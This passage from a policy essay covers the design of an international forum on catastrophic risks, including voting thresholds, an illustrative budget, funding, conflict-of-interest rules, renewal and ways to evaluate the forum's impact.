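A host government will put effort into an agenda it has chosen, but it may drop the previous host's subjects. Co-chairs from different regions are more balanced, but the Global Dialogue gets a new pair every year, so neither has to deal with the consequences. A secretariat keeps track of past promises, but governments may resent officials who decide what ministers discuss.

If the chair rotates among regional groups, the forum also needs a substitute in case a group nominates no one. In October 2024, the coordinator of the Eastern European group told the BWC's staff that the group would not nominate anyone to chair that year's meeting (BWC Meeting of States Parties, 2024). A charter could set a deadline for nominations, after which a vice-chair from another region would take over without a vote.

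The most important safeguard is a right for minorities to add agenda items. Any ten members from at least two regions, or a majority of the forum's scientific experts, should be able to add a danger to the agenda, and no one should be able to remove it. The secretariat should publish the draft and final agendas side by side. If the final agendas keep omitting awkward subjects that were in the drafts, outsiders will know that the clause has failed.

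### The decision rule

Suppose that 163 delegations attend, as at the first Global Dialogue, and that all of them vote.

| Rule | Votes needed in favour | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No delegation objects | 1 |
| 90 per cent | 147 | 17 |
| Two-thirds | 109 | 55 |
| Simple majority | 82 | 82 |

Ninety per cent of 163 is 146.7, so 147 must agree. If 17 refuse, only 146 are left.

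A proposal is much more likely to pass if blocking it takes 17 objectors rather than one. If each delegation independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass under a consensus rule about 19 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, it would pass less than 4 per cent of the time. Under the 90 per cent rule, it would pass more than 99 per cent of the time even if each delegation had a 5 per cent chance of objecting.

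Governments do not decide independently. The 27 members of the European Union could block a proposal under the 90 per cent rule by voting together. Africa's 54 UN members would be one vote short of blocking one under the two-thirds rule.

A 90 per cent rule would probably have saved the failed BWC meeting, though perhaps only narrowly. With 119 delegations, the rule would have required 108 votes in favour, so 12 delegations could have blocked a decision. Russia submitted one of the working papers on behalf of 18 countries, including itself, and eleven of the 18 attended. Co-signing a paper does not commit countries to vote together on procedure, but even if all eleven had done so, they would have been one vote short of blocking.

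Consensus keeps states participating because nobody can outvote them, and a text that every rival accepts carries weight. These benefits matter most when a text creates obligations, which a forum's texts do not. Consensus can also stop members from updating old work. The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which governments coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology, decides by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to the Arrangement's control lists.

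A forum could require a simple majority to settle procedure, two-thirds to adopt a recommendation, and 90 per cent to amend the charter. The secretariat would publish how each government voted on recommendations, so that an outvoted government could show its voters that it had opposed a recommendation. The founders should also put the first rules of procedure in the charter and keep them in force until members change them, so that members do not have to adopt rules again at every session.

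If the voting threshold is too high, members will adopt only texts that require nothing of them, and if it is too low, the losing side will stop attending.

### Sessions, and the months between them

Meeting once a year is often enough to enforce deadlines while still allowing senior officials to attend. More meeting days do not guarantee progress. BWC members planned 18 days of meetings for 2026, 15 of them for a working group on strengthening the convention. The group finished its ninth session in August with only a brief procedural report, and the treaty's staff circulated a seventh revision of the draft a week later, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

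The Center on International Cooperation argues that the period before the second Global Dialogue will determine whether broad participation turns into common understanding. In earlier guidance, it proposed a light secretariat, with a small reference group of governments, companies, academics and campaigners to advise on procedure. Aneja and Gupta would go further and create recurring regional meetings with funding and a mandate to shape the main meeting's priorities. These would bring in people who cannot travel to Geneva, but each would need staff, so a new forum should probably begin with one or two.

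Each recommendation should have a named official in charge of it, and governments should report on it in writing six months after the session. If the secretariat has no reports to publish by then, the forum is only holding annual meetings.

### Emergency meetings

The forum could model its meeting rules on the commission that handled disputes under START I, an American–Soviet nuclear treaty. That commission normally met several times a year, and either side could ask for a special session. But a right to call a meeting does not oblige anyone to attend. As of January 2023, Russia had not met the United States in the successor commission since October 2021.

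In a forum of 163 members, letting any single state call an emergency meeting would be too permissive. If each state had a 2 per cent chance per year of calling one without good reason, the forum would hold about three needless emergency meetings annually. Senior officials would soon stop responding. Requiring a request from five states in at least two regions, or from the chair of the scientific panel, would filter out most false alarms. However, a country that has suffered an accident should be able to call a meeting alone.

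Governments resisted Guterres's Emergency Platform partly because someone could activate it, so the power to call an emergency meeting of the forum should be narrow. Members would meet by video within 72 hours, share what they knew and take no decisions. The forum should rehearse this procedure once a year. If half the members' contact numbers fail in the rehearsal, the forum could not rely on the procedure in an emergency.

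### What a small secretariat might cost

BWC members created their Implementation Support Unit in 2006 to organise meetings and help governments apply the treaty. Five of its officials and an intern served at the December 2025 meeting. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the convention's annual budget at $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The climate panel's budget was once roughly $4.5 million. The Internet Governance Forum's budget is harder to compare because host countries pay most of the cost of its annual meeting.

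The budget below is an example for a forum in Geneva with three standing subjects. The unit costs are rough assumptions, not figures from any of these bodies. The eight staff would be a director, three subject officers, an administrator, and one person each for follow-up, meetings and document security.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Eight staff at $220,000 each | $1,760,000 |
| Two-day annual session, with interpretation and translation | $500,000 |
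| Travel for 120 participants from poorer countries at $4,000 each | $480,000 |
| Six working-group meetings at $60,000 each | $360,000 |
| Expert updates and review of papers | $200,000 |
| One rehearsal and one emergency meeting | $150,000 |
| Audit and outside evaluation | $100,000 |
| Subtotal | $3,550,000 |
| Administrative charge of 13 per cent, the usual UN rate for trust funds | $461,500 |
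| Total | About $4.0 million |

Travel is the easiest item to cut from the budget, so founders who want a cheaper forum will be tempted to cut it. This would save more than half a million dollars, including the administrative charge, but then mostly rich countries and organisations would attend.

### Who pays

Member states can share the cost by a fixed formula, or donors can contribute voluntarily. A paper for the BWC Seventh Review Conference used a formula, dividing the cost of meetings according to the UN scale of assessment and keeping that cost outside the UN's regular budget. If every UN member joined the illustrative forum under this formula, the United States would pay 22 per cent, or about $880,000, and the poorest countries about $40 each. The formula protects the staff if one donor is displeased, but not if governments pay late. UNODA's *Latest Information* links to summaries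 of what countries have paid towards four disarmament conventions, and a forum could publish its own list of late payers.

Voluntary contributions don't require a vote, so they can pay for work that some members would refuse to fund. The convention's support unit relies on them for workshops that help governments apply the treaty, according to CBW Events. The European Union has also supported the convention's working group and preparations for its 2027 review conference. This support is useful, but EU members negotiate at those meetings, so a suspicious government could question the staff's neutrality.

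Spreading the money among many donors makes such suspicions less damaging. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, received voluntary contributions from 44 donors in 2025, including all five permanent members of the Security Council (UNIDIR, 2026). If one donor supplied 40 per cent of the illustrative budget and then left, the forum would lose $1.6 million, roughly the cost of seven of its eight staff. A cap of 15 per cent per donor would limit the loss to $600,000, or fewer than three posts.

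A mixture of funding seems best, with members paying by formula for the staff and the annual session, and donors paying for the rest. Members should approve the work plan as well as the budget, as they do for the unit that supports the treaty banning cluster munitions. Its staff report on what they did under the approved plan, as the CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows, and auditors check the accounts.

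### Conflicts of interest

The General Assembly requires candidates for the scientific panel on AI to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and appointed members must keep their disclosures current. It also asks for public disclosure of voluntary contributions to the panel and the Dialogue. But it doesn't require the Dialogue's co-chairs, session chairs or speakers to disclose their interests, though they can influence the outcome just as much.

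The forum's charter should require chairs, staff, consultants and non-government members of working groups to publish their interests and to leave the room when the group drafts a recommendation that would affect their employer. Government delegates cannot follow this rule strictly, since their job is to represent an interest, but they could at least declare whether their state owns a company or laboratory under discussion.

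Future jobs can also create conflicts of interest. An official who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. A twelve-month waiting period before officials can take such jobs would help, though good candidates may refuse this condition if the forum pays badly. If several staff members leave for the same donor or company, the waiting period is too short or nobody is enforcing it.

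### Renewal

Permanent bodies can plan ahead and keep experienced staff, but they can also outlive their usefulness. A forum with an expiry date has to justify its renewal, though its staff may spend the last year campaigning to keep their jobs. If the forum decides by consensus, one hostile member can close it by objecting to an extension, so the founders should consider the decision rule when they choose the date.

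One workable arrangement is a seven-year mandate. Outside evaluators would report in the fifth year, members would vote in the sixth, and a simple majority could renew the mandate for another seven years. If members voted against renewal, the staff would have a year to hand over unfinished work. The charter should specify what happens if members never hold the vote, since the Global Dialogue's founding resolution leaves that unclear. Ending the forum is the better default, because if it cannot get members to vote on renewal, it is probably getting little else from them.

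### Would another forum split attention?

The Center on International Cooperation cites a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025, so diplomats may reasonably ask whether they need another.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared one central institution with many scattered ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They found that a central body can have more political power and avoid duplicated work. It also costs less to take part in, which matters most to small states. Having many bodies also lets governments pick whichever favours them. But large institutions can be slow and brittle, and combining strict rules with wide membership is hard.

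Forum shopping is sometimes helpful. Supporters of a ban on landmines grew frustrated with a UN negotiation that ran by consensus, left it, and completed their own treaty in 1997. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that the design details matter most, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than fragmentation.

They were writing mainly about institutions that might make rules. A forum that cannot make rules would have little of the power that is an argument for a central body, but it would still take up officials' time. If each of 163 governments sent two officials, who each spent ten days preparing and four days travelling and attending, the total would be 4,564 working days, or about 21 years of one person's work. That is more than twice as much labour as the forum's eight staff do in a year, and none of it would appear in the forum's budget. For a ministry with only two officials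 on technology policy, the forum would take up about 6 per cent of their working year.

Aneja and Gupta raise a harder objection. They argue that people have already documented many of AI's harms and suggested solutions in earlier forums, so action is needed more than new places to talk. Their argument is persuasive for familiar harms, but less so for a danger as new as mirror life.

The obvious alternative is to add a session on existential risk to a meeting that already exists.

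| Existing meeting | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | Open to every government, with companies present | Civilian AI only, and new co-chairs choose the topics each year |
| BWC meetings | Officials who know biological weapons | One government can stop the discussion |
| Internet Governance Forum | Permanent, and anyone can propose a session | Few delegates responsible for weapons or laboratories |

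None of these could easily take on famine after a loss of sunlight, but an added session would be a cheap way to test demand. Three staff, a small evaluation and two one-day sessions a year alongside existing meetings would cost about $1 million on the assumptions above. Founders could run this for two years and build a separate forum only if officials asked for more time than the host meetings could give. They should first ask governments which existing work to build on. Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue's organisers with asking this rather than assuming the Dialogue would be useful.

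### Tests to fix in advance

The founders should set written criteria for success before the first session, while nobody has a record to defend. The thresholds below are examples for the first three years.

| Test | Threshold | How people could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| New information | Ten disclosures that outside experts confirm were new to most participants | Companies save routine results to announce at the forum |
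| Recommendations adopted | At least ten governments carry out 30 per cent of the recommendations | Members recommend what they already do |
| Changes in policy or practice | An evaluator verifies 12 changes by governments or companies | Governments pass rules and never enforce them |
| Attendance by states that matter | Eight of ten countries, named in advance for each subject, send officials with authority to act | Ministers read a speech and leave |

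Measures of activity are easier to collect but much less informative. UNIDIR reports that attendance at its events more than doubled in 2025, to over 20,000 people, and that readers in 193 countries downloaded its work. Those figures show demand, but a reader may admire a report on missile risks without acting on it.

Total attendance can mislead in the same way. Aneja and Gupta say that the United States was either absent from the Geneva session of the Dialogue or only marginally involved. Most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers is American, so a count of 163 countries made the session look more complete than it was. For a session on crop failure, the absence of a few large grain exporters might matter more.

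### Warning signs

A forum rarely fails all at once, so the evaluator should check every year for gradual decline.

The evaluator can easily detect repeated declarations by marking every paragraph that only restates an earlier text. If more than half the paragraphs are marked two years running, members have run out of new things they are willing to agree on. The evaluator can detect agenda drift by checking the timetable. A forum that spends 70 per cent of its hours on its standing subjects in the first year and 30 per cent in the fourth has changed its purpose without amending its charter.

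Powerful states usually lose interest before they leave. They send an ambassador instead of a department head, then a junior diplomat, then nobody. The secretariat should record the rank and ministry of each delegate from the countries named in advance, and telephone a country's government the first time the rank drops.

Funder control is the hardest sign to see because donors seldom need to give orders. Staff may avoid a subject because they expect trouble. The evaluator could compare the time each subject gets with its sources of funding. The evaluator could also check whether the forum has ever published anything that embarrassed a large donor, and treat five years without an example as suspicious.

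The charter should set out what happens when these signs appear. For example, it could require members to hold the renewal vote early if two of them appear in the same year.

### What would have happened anyway

A government's adoption of a recommendation is weak evidence that the forum works, because the government may have already planned to do what the forum recommended. The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence, since in most years none would have happened without the forum.

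One way to estimate the difference the forum makes is to have independent forecasters predict, for every draft recommendation, how many governments would act within three years if the forum did not exist. Their answers would be sealed. Suppose the forum makes 40 recommendations and the forecasters expect 7 to succeed anyway. If 12 succeed, the best estimate is that the forum added five. Three years of the illustrative budget come to $12 million, so each extra success cost about $2.4 million. If the correct forecast was ten, the forum added only two, at $6 million each. The evaluator should therefore publish a range of estimates.

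The secretariat can also run a small experiment to test its follow-up. It might take 20 recommendations of similar difficulty and choose ten at random for intensive follow-up, with letters, visits and offers of technical help. The other ten would get the same treatment a year later. If governments adopt six of the first ten and three of the second during that year, the follow-up may have worked, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 18 per cent of the time. If the same pattern held for five years, with 30 adoptions out of 50 against 15 out of 50, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Recommendations about urgent dangers should be left out of the experiment.

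Comparisons with countries that stayed away are easier to make but provide weaker evidence. For example, the share of participating countries with rules on DNA screening might rise from 10 to 40 per cent, while the share among similar absent countries rises from 10 to 30 per cent. The forum may have caused the extra ten-point rise, or the countries that attended may have already cared more about pathogens. Absent countries may also copy the rules, which would hide some of the forum's effect.

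Interviews can help to separate these explanations. The evaluator should ask officials when they first considered a measure, who opposed it, and what changed the opponents' minds. People who lost the argument inside their ministry are especially useful to interview because they have little reason to flatter the forum. If they say they lost because of a test result they heard about in a working group, and dated memos support their account, that is better evidence of the forum's influence than many participants saying they were satisfied.
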